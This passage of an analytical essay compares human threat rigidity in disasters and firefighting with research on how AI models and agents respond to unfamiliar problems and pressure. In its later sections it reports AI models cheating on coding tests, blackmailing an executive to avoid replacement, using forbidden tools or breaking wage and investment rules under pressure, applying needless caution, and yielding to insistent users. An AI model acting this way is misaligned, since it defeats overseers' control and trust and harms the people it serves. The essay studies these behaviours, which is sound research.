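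Basbøll is right that the belief was not especially stubborn. Still, Sallee told investigators that he looked at the fire after landing and "decided it wasn't bad". Both survivors recalled that the crew was not worried even at about 5:40 p.m., roughly 15 minutes before most of them died. The crew underestimated the fire while they felt safe, so threat cannot have caused the mistake.

In the 1985 Butte fire in Idaho, firefighters with different training survived by falling back on what they had practised. The fire trapped 73 of them for one to two hours, but they had already cleared safety zones larger than football fields, and they carried reflective shelters that they had learned to use. Rothermel reports that they were badly frightened, yet none of them ran, and they followed their leaders' orders to move from hotter to cooler areas. Five went to the hospital and nobody died. Investigators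 thought that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and safety zones.

### When the first idea is expert judgment

Gary Klein, a psychologist, studied decisions like these by interviewing experienced fireground commanders, who direct firefighters at a fire. He and his colleagues published the results in 1986 as *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They had expected commanders to compare at least two options, but most commanders said they hadn't compared any. In about 80% of the decisions, the commanders recognized the kind of situation they were in, and a suitable action came to mind with it.

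Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. When a commander has time, he imagines carrying out the first action that occurs to him. He goes ahead if he foresees no problem, and otherwise adjusts the plan or moves on to the next one, without ranking the options. For instance, a commander who thinks of sending a crew up an inside staircase might picture the stairs giving way and choose a ladder instead.

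The commander is acting on a goal, because he checks his action against the outcome he expects, and he may be fast only because he has seen many fires. An observer might still call this threat rigidity, because the commander considers few options, decides alone and usually does something he has done many times before.

Experience can also help people recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. A less experienced officer might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

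Klein's interviews relied on commanders' memories of their decisions, and people are not always aware of how they decide. Klein also could not find out how the options the commanders never considered would have turned out, so "it worked" can mean only that nothing terrible happened. Long experience also has dangers. Weick cites a finding that firefighters are at greatest risk in their first two years and again after 10 to 15 years, and suggests that veterans come to think they have seen everything. That could be true, but veterans may also take on more dangerous work.

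Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where situations follow regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. House fires often meet these conditions, but a blocked runway in fog at an unfamiliar airport meets them much less, even for a pilot with 11,700 hours of flying experience.

### What single cases can establish

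A single case can disprove a claim about what always happens. Dodge's escape fire at Mann Gulch refutes the claim that people never invent anything under mortal threat, and one company that invests heavily because it sees an opportunity refutes the claim that only a threat will make companies do so. Cases can also show the order of events, which researchers who study firms usually have to guess. The Tenerife recording shows who raised doubts, when, and what the captain answered.

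Case studies cannot show how common something is, and disasters are an especially misleading sample. Suppose crews face 1,000 emergencies. In 900 they use a practised response, and 1% of these end in disaster. In the other 100 they improvise, and 5% end in disaster. A researcher who studies only the disasters will find nine crews that stuck to routine and five that improvised. Routine will look like the main cause, even though disaster was five times as likely when crews improvised.

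Case studies also leave room for hindsight. Because we know the runway at Tenerife was blocked, the captain's confidence looks like a symptom, but the same confidence would have attracted no attention on a clear runway. An analyst who can choose which response counts as well-learned can also nearly always find one that matches what people did. At Mann Gulch, carrying tools, running away and following the four guidelines are among the candidates, and they do not all lead to the same prediction.

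Near misses would make better case studies, because they include crews whose practised response worked. But they are hard to learn from. James March and his colleagues observed that when pilots narrowly avoid a collision, the event can be taken as proof of either danger or safety.

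## How AI models respond to unfamiliar problems

Researchers can establish what an AI model has learned best more easily than they could for the people in the case studies, because they often know roughly what the model's training rewarded and can give it the same problem hundreds of times. They can also study novelty without threat, although the two usually occur together in a crisis. If a model already falls back on familiar answers when a problem is merely unfamiliar, its doing so under pressure is little evidence that the pressure was the cause.

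A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train the network by giving it examples, scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then finetune it, which means training it further on example answers or rewarding the answers that people or programs rate highly.

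Training shapes how a model handles inputs that resemble its training examples. Its response to an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those examples, is mostly a by-product. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that language models often stick to learned patterns when the context changes. It cites work that traces this partly to next-word prediction, which favors completing a common pattern over working out the problem.

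### When the input carries little information

A neural network may give nearly the same answer to every input that is unfamiliar enough. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images or texts became less like the training data, networks' answers moved toward a constant. This constant was usually close to the "optimal constant solution", the single answer that would have done best in training if given for every input. A weather forecaster who did the same in a city where it rains on 30% of days would forecast a 30% chance of rain every day.

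Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signals it receives by weights and typically adds a constant. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training data. A very unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer while the constants stay the same. If each of five layers passed on half as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, only about 3% as much would reach the output, and the constants would largely determine the answer. Kang and colleagues calculated what the last layers would produce with no incoming signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimize average loss on the training data if the model ignored its input.

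The default therefore depends on how training scores each answer. In one experiment, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Suppose 70% of the training images show cars. A network that ignored the images and always answered "car" would average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points, so it would do better to abstain. Guessing would score better than abstaining only if it were right more than 80% of the time. The real experiment had ten equally common classes, so a blind guess averaged −3.5 points. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more often.

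They also trained an ordinary classifier, which learned only to name the correct class. It almost never abstained, however noisy the images were, because "abstain" was never the correct label in training. The two networks did about equally well on familiar images, so one could not have predicted from that performance how differently they would behave on unfamiliar ones.

This kind of default is not quite a dominant response. The first network seldom abstained on familiar images, so abstaining was not its most practised behavior. It abstained on noisy images because that was the best choice when the image provided no useful information. A person who behaved like this would respond to a strange situation with whatever is safest on average, even if they had rarely done it before.

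Kang and colleagues found the drift in eight datasets, but they also report exceptions. Adversarial inputs, images deliberately altered to fool a network, produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the answers away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled. The researchers suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. If so, a familiar cue determined the answer even though the photographs as a whole were unfamiliar.

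According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), some networks extend the last trend they learned instead of settling on a constant, depending on their design. A network that estimates house prices from floor area might give an absurdly high figure for an enormous building, while one that works from photographs might give roughly the average price. The average may be the more dangerous error because it looks plausible.

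### Blind guesses in language models

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and most classified images. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for similar behavior in Llama 2 7B, a small language model. They found that the model's default response came from a narrower source, the finetuning questions that were beyond its knowledge. The model was unlikely to learn the right answers to these questions, but it could still improve its score by learning what kind of answer they usually had.

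In one multiple-choice test, the answer to every hard finetuning question was B or C. On new questions, the model chose B or C more often as the questions became less familiar. In a trivia test, the researchers labeled the hard finetuning questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions got harder. This effect depended on which questions had the label, because when the researchers put the same number of labels on random questions, the model gave that answer about equally often on easy and hard questions.

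Rewards worked the same way. On a four-choice question, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining lost no points, it increasingly abstained.

These experiments are good evidence that training determines what a language model does when it lacks an answer, because the researchers changed only the training and the model's default response changed too. Developers can use this to make a model cautious, provided they can tell which training questions it cannot answer. However, the test questions had the same form as the finetuning questions and were unfamiliar only in content, whereas a real emergency may be unfamiliar in both.

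### Riddles with the trick removed

A new problem can also look very familiar. This is closer to the situations that threat-rigidity theory describes, in which an old response seems to fit but doesn't. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this kind of problem with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. The researchers changed a few words in each riddle so that it no longer needed a trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

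Nine language models each answered real riddles and altered versions of them ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who each tried three of each kind, did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). In about nine-tenths of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick when a plain answer would have been correct.

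Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model did this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. The effect on the altered twin was fairly modest. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving it by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

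The models also differed greatly from one another, as these six of the nine show:

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |

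Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but mostly adapted to the altered versions. A model can therefore memorize a riddle and still adapt when the riddle is altered. The study doesn't explain why Gemini adapted so much better than Claude.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized solution to fall back on, while the models often did. People can also get stuck on a method once they have learned it, as the water-jar experiments showed. A fairer test would teach people the real riddles before giving them the altered ones.

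It may also be sensible to look for a trick, since most questions that sound like riddles have one. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday presumably has a trick in mind. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be a rational inference, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. They also accepted some unexpected answers if these were logically valid, so the low scores aren't only due to a strict answer key.

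If familiar wording triggers an old solution, the same problem should be easier in new words. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this by making famous puzzles trivially easy. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and every chameleon ends up maroon. A third version keeps the easy logic but replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

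On the 64 puzzles that had all three versions, GPT-4o solved 58% of the originals, 33% of the easy versions and 52% of the reworded easy versions. All nine models did better when the easy puzzles were reworded. Many of the failures therefore came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle rather than from an inability to do the reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors on 149 variations of 25 well-known puzzles, where models often repeated a stock solution that no longer fitted.

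Models can also reuse an old method and still answer correctly, so counting wrong answers would miss these cases. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become the same color, but it reworked the algebra from the original puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could simply pair off.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

None of the models in the riddle study used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so the study measured something close to their first responses. People may rely more on habit when they have less working memory available, and writing out intermediate steps might similarly help a model rely less on well-learned responses.

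Extended reasoning seems to help somewhat. On all 97 puzzles that Malek and colleagues made easy, GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the easy versions. Two models that do use it fell less, o3 from 87.6% to 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and even o3 did worse on the easy versions, whose answers should have been obvious.

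Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with extended reasoning on and off. Each of the 100 questions has a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%, a gain of only about three questions each. It lowered scores in some categories, but each category had only five questions, so one question could shift a score by 20 points.

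A model can score higher on unfamiliar problems without noticing what is unusual about them. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model that recommends driving may have taken this into account, or it may simply favor driving.

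To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the best choice. A model's score is the rate at which it chose the cautious option when that option was necessary, minus the rate at which it chose it when it was unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all the necessary cases and 18% of the unnecessary ones, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 chose it in 92% and 31%, for a score of 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, but the researchers kept only the scenarios on which the raters mostly agreed, which inflates this figure.

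All ten models applied nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so a default can be too cautious as well as too careless. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions did not improve its score on the pairs. The prompt may have made the model more cautious without making it better at recognizing when caution was necessary. The pairs follow the same logic as outcome devaluation in the experiments on habit.

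Li and colleagues also measured how seven openly available models' preference for walking changed as the distance to the car wash increased from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there either way. But in all seven models, the preference for walking faded gradually with distance, much as it did when the errand was a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount. Suppose a short distance adds 8 points in favor of walking and the need for the car subtracts 5, so the model recommends walking. If a longer distance adds only 3 points, the model recommends driving. This is more like the competing response tendencies of drive theory than following a rule.

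More capable models aren't necessarily more flexible. *MedEinst* (2026) tested whether models would abandon a familiar diagnosis when subtle details of a case pointed to another one, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its performance on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of these cases, more often than some less capable models. A model that has learned the common patterns better will do well on ordinary cases but may have more trouble overriding those patterns. On the riddles, similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the real ones than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 but fewer of the altered ones.

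However, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88 on Li and colleagues' pairs, slightly above the human raters. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The finding that similarly capable models can differ so much may hold up longer, and it means that a good score on standard problems is weak evidence of how a model will handle altered ones.

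### One favorite among several correct answers

In all these tests the familiar answer is wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a model prefers that answer or can't find a better one. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) avoided this problem by using puzzles with several correct answers. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cara can't work on Wednesday. There are four valid schedules, and a model with no preference would give each about equally often.

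Hou and Tang gave four openly available models puzzles of this kind, each with five items to place and two, four or six solutions, and posed each puzzle 32 times. When there were six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% expected from random choice. Pairs of the three main models also had the same most common solution on 63% to 81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

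The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added clues that ruled out every solution but one, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before. This shows that a model can have a strong default and still be able to do something else. The clues also made the puzzles easier, so the result doesn't show that the models had considered those solutions the first time.

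The models' favorite solution was often the first one that a particular search would reach. Someone scheduling the three workers in alphabetical order would put Anna on Monday, find that Ben has to take Wednesday, and give Cara Tuesday. Someone who began with Cara, because she has the fewest options, would put her on Monday, Anna on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. On new puzzles, the rule of starting with the most restricted item predicted the models' favorite 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess. Hou and Tang don't claim that the models search this way, and the rule leaves many answers unexplained.

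If the rule is roughly right, the model defaults to a method rather than a memorized answer, and that method can lead to a solution the model has never produced before. Managers might similarly apply an old way of making decisions to a new crisis and arrive at a plan that looks original, so an outsider who compared only their plans would not see that they had reused the method.

Telling the models to pick a valid solution at random changed the range of their answers by no more than about 2 percentage points, whereas shuffling the way the puzzle was presented widened it by 28 to 39 points. In a separate series of models, the default was already present after finetuning on example answers, before any training with rewards, so many examples can apparently create a strong default without rewards.

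These were small puzzles with a known set of solutions, and none of the models was among the most capable. There may not be such a clear favorite among solutions to open-ended problems.

### Getting stuck within a conversation

A model might also get stuck on a method it has only just used. In the closest equivalent to the water-jar task, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o on sums with a missing number. Some, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, needed several steps. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, had a shortcut, because the missing number is just 5 + 9. If models form mental sets as people do, those that had just seen the longer problems should miss the shortcut more often.

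The results from Haq and colleagues don't show that the models formed a mental set. Seeing the longer problems first mostly raised accuracy on the shortcut problems or left it unchanged, and it didn't change the number of steps in correct solutions. Haq and colleagues infer a mental set because the models used three steps instead of one when asked to reason step by step. But the models used three steps whether or not they had seen the longer problems first, so the instruction is a much more likely cause. With only six problems in each condition, one extra correct answer changed a score by 17 percentage points.

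Hou and Tang provide better evidence that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. When they left one of a model's previous answers in the conversation, the model became 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to give that answer again. But leaving the answer in barely changed how often the model found a different solution when new clues required one.

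## How AI agents behave under pressure

The models in those tests faced unfamiliar problems, but with no deadlines or threatened losses. Researchers have added pressure mostly to tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a search engine or an e-mail program, to carry out a task in many steps. Pressure here means text or events that present a model with deadlines, losses, repeated failure, replacement or a user's insistence. The term doesn't imply that the model feels stress.

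If threat rigidity applied to AI agents, pressure would make them use fewer sources of information and repeat the behavior that training had made most likely. Much of the evidence instead concerns agents breaking rules they normally follow. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart because developers train agents both to finish tasks and to obey rules. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task may be following its training to finish tasks more strongly than before.

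### Gemini near defeat in Pokémon

The behavior that looks most like threat rigidity appeared when Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player leads a team of creatures through battles and mazes. An appendix to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model played. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that connected the model to the game. The software gave the model a map of the places it had explored and a pathfinding tool, which was a second copy of the model instructed to work out a route.

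Google uses the term "agent panic" for something Gemini 2.5 Pro did while playing Pokémon. When its team was low on health or had few moves left, the model's written reasoning kept repeating that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon immediately. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and for stretches of the game it stopped using the pathfinding tool. This happened often enough that people watching online noticed.

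Concentrating on healing is sensible when a team is close to defeat, so the repetition alone is weak evidence of rigidity. The neglected tool is stronger evidence, because a player who wants to leave a dungeon quickly needs a route, and the model had stopped using its best source of routes. In threat-rigidity theory, this would count as restriction of information.

But this is only an observation, and Google does not report how often the model used the tool when its team was healthy. A team is also likely to be weak after a long stretch in a difficult place, so the length or difficulty could explain the change. The model's remarks about healing also stayed in its notes, so earlier repetition might have caused more repetition without any effect of danger, as it did in Hou and Tang's puzzles. Researchers could test whether danger caused the change fairly easily by restarting the game from the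 same point with a healthy team.

The same model also got stuck when it was in no danger. In later remakes of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original has no tea, and the guard wants a drink from a vending machine instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. It was applying knowledge of a very similar game, much as other models gave the famous answer to an altered riddle. For the second run, Zhang instructed the model to disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind.

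Repeated failure sometimes ended in a new solution. On one sloping road, the model was trapped because the software couldn't press buttons quickly enough to get out. Walking and the two usual means of escape all failed. After four hours, the model used Fly, a move players normally use to travel between towns. Google argues that the model can't have learned this solution from its training data, because the trap doesn't exist in the ordinary game. The episode shows that a model can still move beyond its first responses after hours of failure. It doesn't show what the model would have done in danger, because its team in the game was not close to defeat.

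An earlier Pokémon agent became inconsistent under pressure. *PokeLLMon* (2024) reports that when the agent faced a powerful opponent, it often switched creatures on consecutive turns instead of fighting, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning first. *PokeLLMon* calls this behavior panic too, although constantly changing plans is nearly the opposite of repeating a single one.

### Desperation and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

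*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas describing a model as panicking relies on how its text sounds. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular emotions.

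The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. To find the pattern for desperation, they averaged the activations across the desperate stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is a list of numbers called the "desperate" vector.

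Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers, averaging (5, 3) in the desperate stories and (3, 2) across all the stories. The "desperate" vector would be the difference, (2, 1). Researchers can measure how far the model's activations point in that direction at any moment. They can also steer the model by adding the vector while it works, so that activations of (4, 4) become (6, 5).

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When researchers changed only the number in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming words, so they can represent a fictional character's emotion in one paragraph and the assistant's in the next. In people under stress, by contrast,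 cortisol stays high for some time after they take their hand out of ice water.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes two experiments that involve pressure. In the first, the model had to write programs that could pass their tests only by cheating. One program had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The model's first attempt was correct but too slow. It then identified a mathematical property shared by all the lists in the tests and wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general.

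The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It weakened once the shortcut passed the tests. This pattern alone wouldn't show that the vector affected the model's behavior, so the researchers also used steering. Across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more when they added the "desperate" vector and less when they added the "calm" vector.

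The steering experiment is good evidence that the vector affects cheating, because the researchers set the vector's strength themselves. But steering may push activations further than ordinary failure does, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's usual cheating the vector explains. Each failure also gave the model information. After several honest programs had proved too slow, it had good reason to try something else, whether or not it was desperate.

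This model changed its method and abandoned the purpose of the task, which was to write a program that worked. A rigid model would have kept submitting small variations on its first program. Still, this one may have been drawing on something it had learned. Anthropic suggests that models learn from human writing how people in various emotional states behave, and rely on this when later training hasn't covered a situation. If so, the cheating would come from earlier training, much as Barthol and Ku thought that people under stress return to what they learned first.

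In the second test, the model played an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's e-mails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, while the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the snapshot's rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Blackmail is not an assistant's most practised response, so the behaviour looks like a departure from training rather than rigidity.

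Other emotions had effects that a single scale of arousal can't explain. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, although nervousness, like desperation, is a state of high arousal. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage, which drive theory would not predict.

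The model's text also did not reliably reflect its internal state. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated more often and its text included outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Anyone who looked only for frantic language, as the people watching Gemini did, would have missed these cases.

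### Forbidden tools in PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on a much larger set of tasks. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent had a job to finish and two tools that could do it, one safe and one forbidden. The researchers told the agent that both tools would achieve the same result, that it must not use the forbidden one, and what harm would follow if it did. The scenarios involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. The tools were simulated.

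The researchers then sent up to twelve messages that applied increasing pressure, often from increasingly senior people. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or the threat of replacing the agent. Agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average when they received all the messages, compared with 18.6% when they received none. Four of the twelve models raised the average without pressure considerably, and the other eight each had a rate below 16%. The models knew the rule, since more than 99% of the time they answered that they couldn't use the forbidden tool when the researchers asked them directly.

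However, every correct attempt to use the safe tool produced an error, and the researchers told the agent that the underlying system was at fault. The rigid response would therefore have been to keep trying the safe tool, as Facit kept investing in mechanical calculators. Agents that eventually broke the rule had tried the safe tool only about three times on average. The main finding, that agents abandoned the permitted method, is thus the reverse of rigidity.

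Neither tool was the best choice. An agent could also stop and conclude that it couldn't finish the job safely. If it stopped, it received a stronger message and had to choose again. GPT-4o stopped work in 52% of rounds but still used the forbidden tool in 46% of scenarios.

The comparison has a problem because the runs differed in length. An agent had one round of up to 12 turns without pressure, but 13 rounds and up to 156 turns under full pressure. Because a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as a failure, the longer runs gave agents more opportunities to fail, and they would have failed more often even if the messages had no effect.

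A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios in the first round. If its chance of doing so stayed at 4.7% in every round, its chance of failing at least once in 13 rounds would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 0.47

That is almost exactly the 46.1% that Sehwag and colleagues observed. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for seven of the models:

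| Model | Failures without pressure | Failures at full pressure | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Over 99% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | Over 99% |

The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally tempting. If a model is very likely to fail in some scenarios and almost certain not to in others, extra rounds make less difference, so the last column is a maximum. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded its maximum, so its chance of failing must have risen after the first round. For the other eleven, the additional opportunities to fail could explain the whole increase, although this doesn't prove that they did.

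Even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cause is uncertain. By the later rounds, an agent had received several threatening messages, and the safe tool had failed repeatedly. Either could have made it turn to the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues note that many violations came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's. But an agent that has stopped work can act again only after the next message arrives, so many of its violations would follow a message even if the wording made no difference. A better control would give some agents the same number of rounds and errors, but with neutral requests to continue.

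Another comparison in the experiment avoids this problem because both conditions used the same pressure. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the same warnings about harm, the average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Much of the models' caution therefore seems to have been a learned response to alarming words in the tools' names.

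### Comparisons of equal length

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, as agents in simulated economic jobs. Each run lasted 30 periods, and the agent remembered earlier ones. Pressure rose in one version, where the performance target became steadily harder, while in the other the target stayed at its starting level. Agents had the same number of opportunities in both versions.

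Agents with a fixed target kept to the rules. When the target was made harder, some agents began to break the rules once they could no longer meet it legally. For example, 100 hours of work at a minimum wage of $15 costs at least $1,500, so an agent can legally meet a labor budget of $1,600 but not one of $1,400. Three of the eight models never paid less than the minimum wage, even after the target had become impossible to meet legally.

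This is much better evidence that the agents' circumstances changed their behavior, because the length of a run can't explain the difference. The agents that broke the rules also changed what they did as the target changed, whereas an agent acting out of habit would have kept paying the same wage and missed the target. However, the pressure increased as the target became impossible, so the two effects can't be separated. An agent might have broken the rule just as readily if it had faced the impossible target in the first period, with no gradual build-up.

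Ling and colleagues also tested single decisions, and found that the source of the pressure could matter more than its strength. In one set of cases, an agent managing investments had a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When a user explicitly asked it to exceed the limit, none of the eight models complied. When the agent had a target for returns and no such request, two models exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time. Refusing an improper request seems to be a well-trained response in these models, but one that isn't triggered when a target gives them a reason to do the same thing.

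Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured how well five models followed rules and how often they succeeded at tasks such as planning a trip. They made the high-pressure versions urgent and hard to complete within the rules. GPT-4o satisfied 71% of the rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, but its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. It seems to have gained some of its successes by breaking rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-keeping fell from 69% to 47%, and its success rate fell from 66% to 59%. Success also fell in two of the other three models, so deliberately trading safety for results can't explain every case.

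Jiang and Tang describe one case in which they changed only the urgency. An agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. With reminders of the urgency, the agent searched for trains, found none that would arrive in time and booked a flight as an exception. Without the reminders, it also found no suitable train, but it explained that no permitted route existed. This comparison tests the effect of urgency directly, but it is a single example.

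The researchers also tried hiding signs of urgency and failed attempts from the part of the agent that made plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-keeping then fell by 13 percentage points instead of 22, but GPT-4o's improved less, falling by 15 instead of 17. Because they hid both at once, the test can't show whether urgency or failure had done more harm.

Pressure can also make an agent behave more appropriately. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports experiments in which agents negotiated under a time limit. With the same limit, they adapted to the deadline better when a message on every turn reminded them to act with urgency than when they saw a numerical countdown. The agents had been too slow to react to the deadline, so urgency made them less rigid without making them break any rule.

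### An insistent user

A user can put pressure on a model by refusing to accept its answer. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested this on 60 models from 13 companies. He wrote conversations in which a user insists on something over four turns, and sent the same messages to every model regardless of its replies. In one, a math teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, someone wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Parikh decided in advance what position a model should keep, and counted the model as folding if it gave up that position in any reply.

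Repeating an answer after a user rejects it is rigid in a narrow sense, but it is the right response when the user is wrong about arithmetic. Models gave in to the user in 22% of conversations in a first set of three scenes and 34% in a second set of six. Newer and more capable models gave in less often. The correlation between giving in and a public capability index was −0.64 in the first set and −0.69 in the second. Parikh couldn't tell whether capability or recency mattered more because the two were so closely linked in this group of models.

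Some of the models that folded were complying with a request, not responding to pressure. In the conversations about the doctor's note, 94% of the models that folded did so in their first reply, before the user had pushed. When users wanted encouragement for a bad plan, however, models mostly folded on the third or fourth turn.

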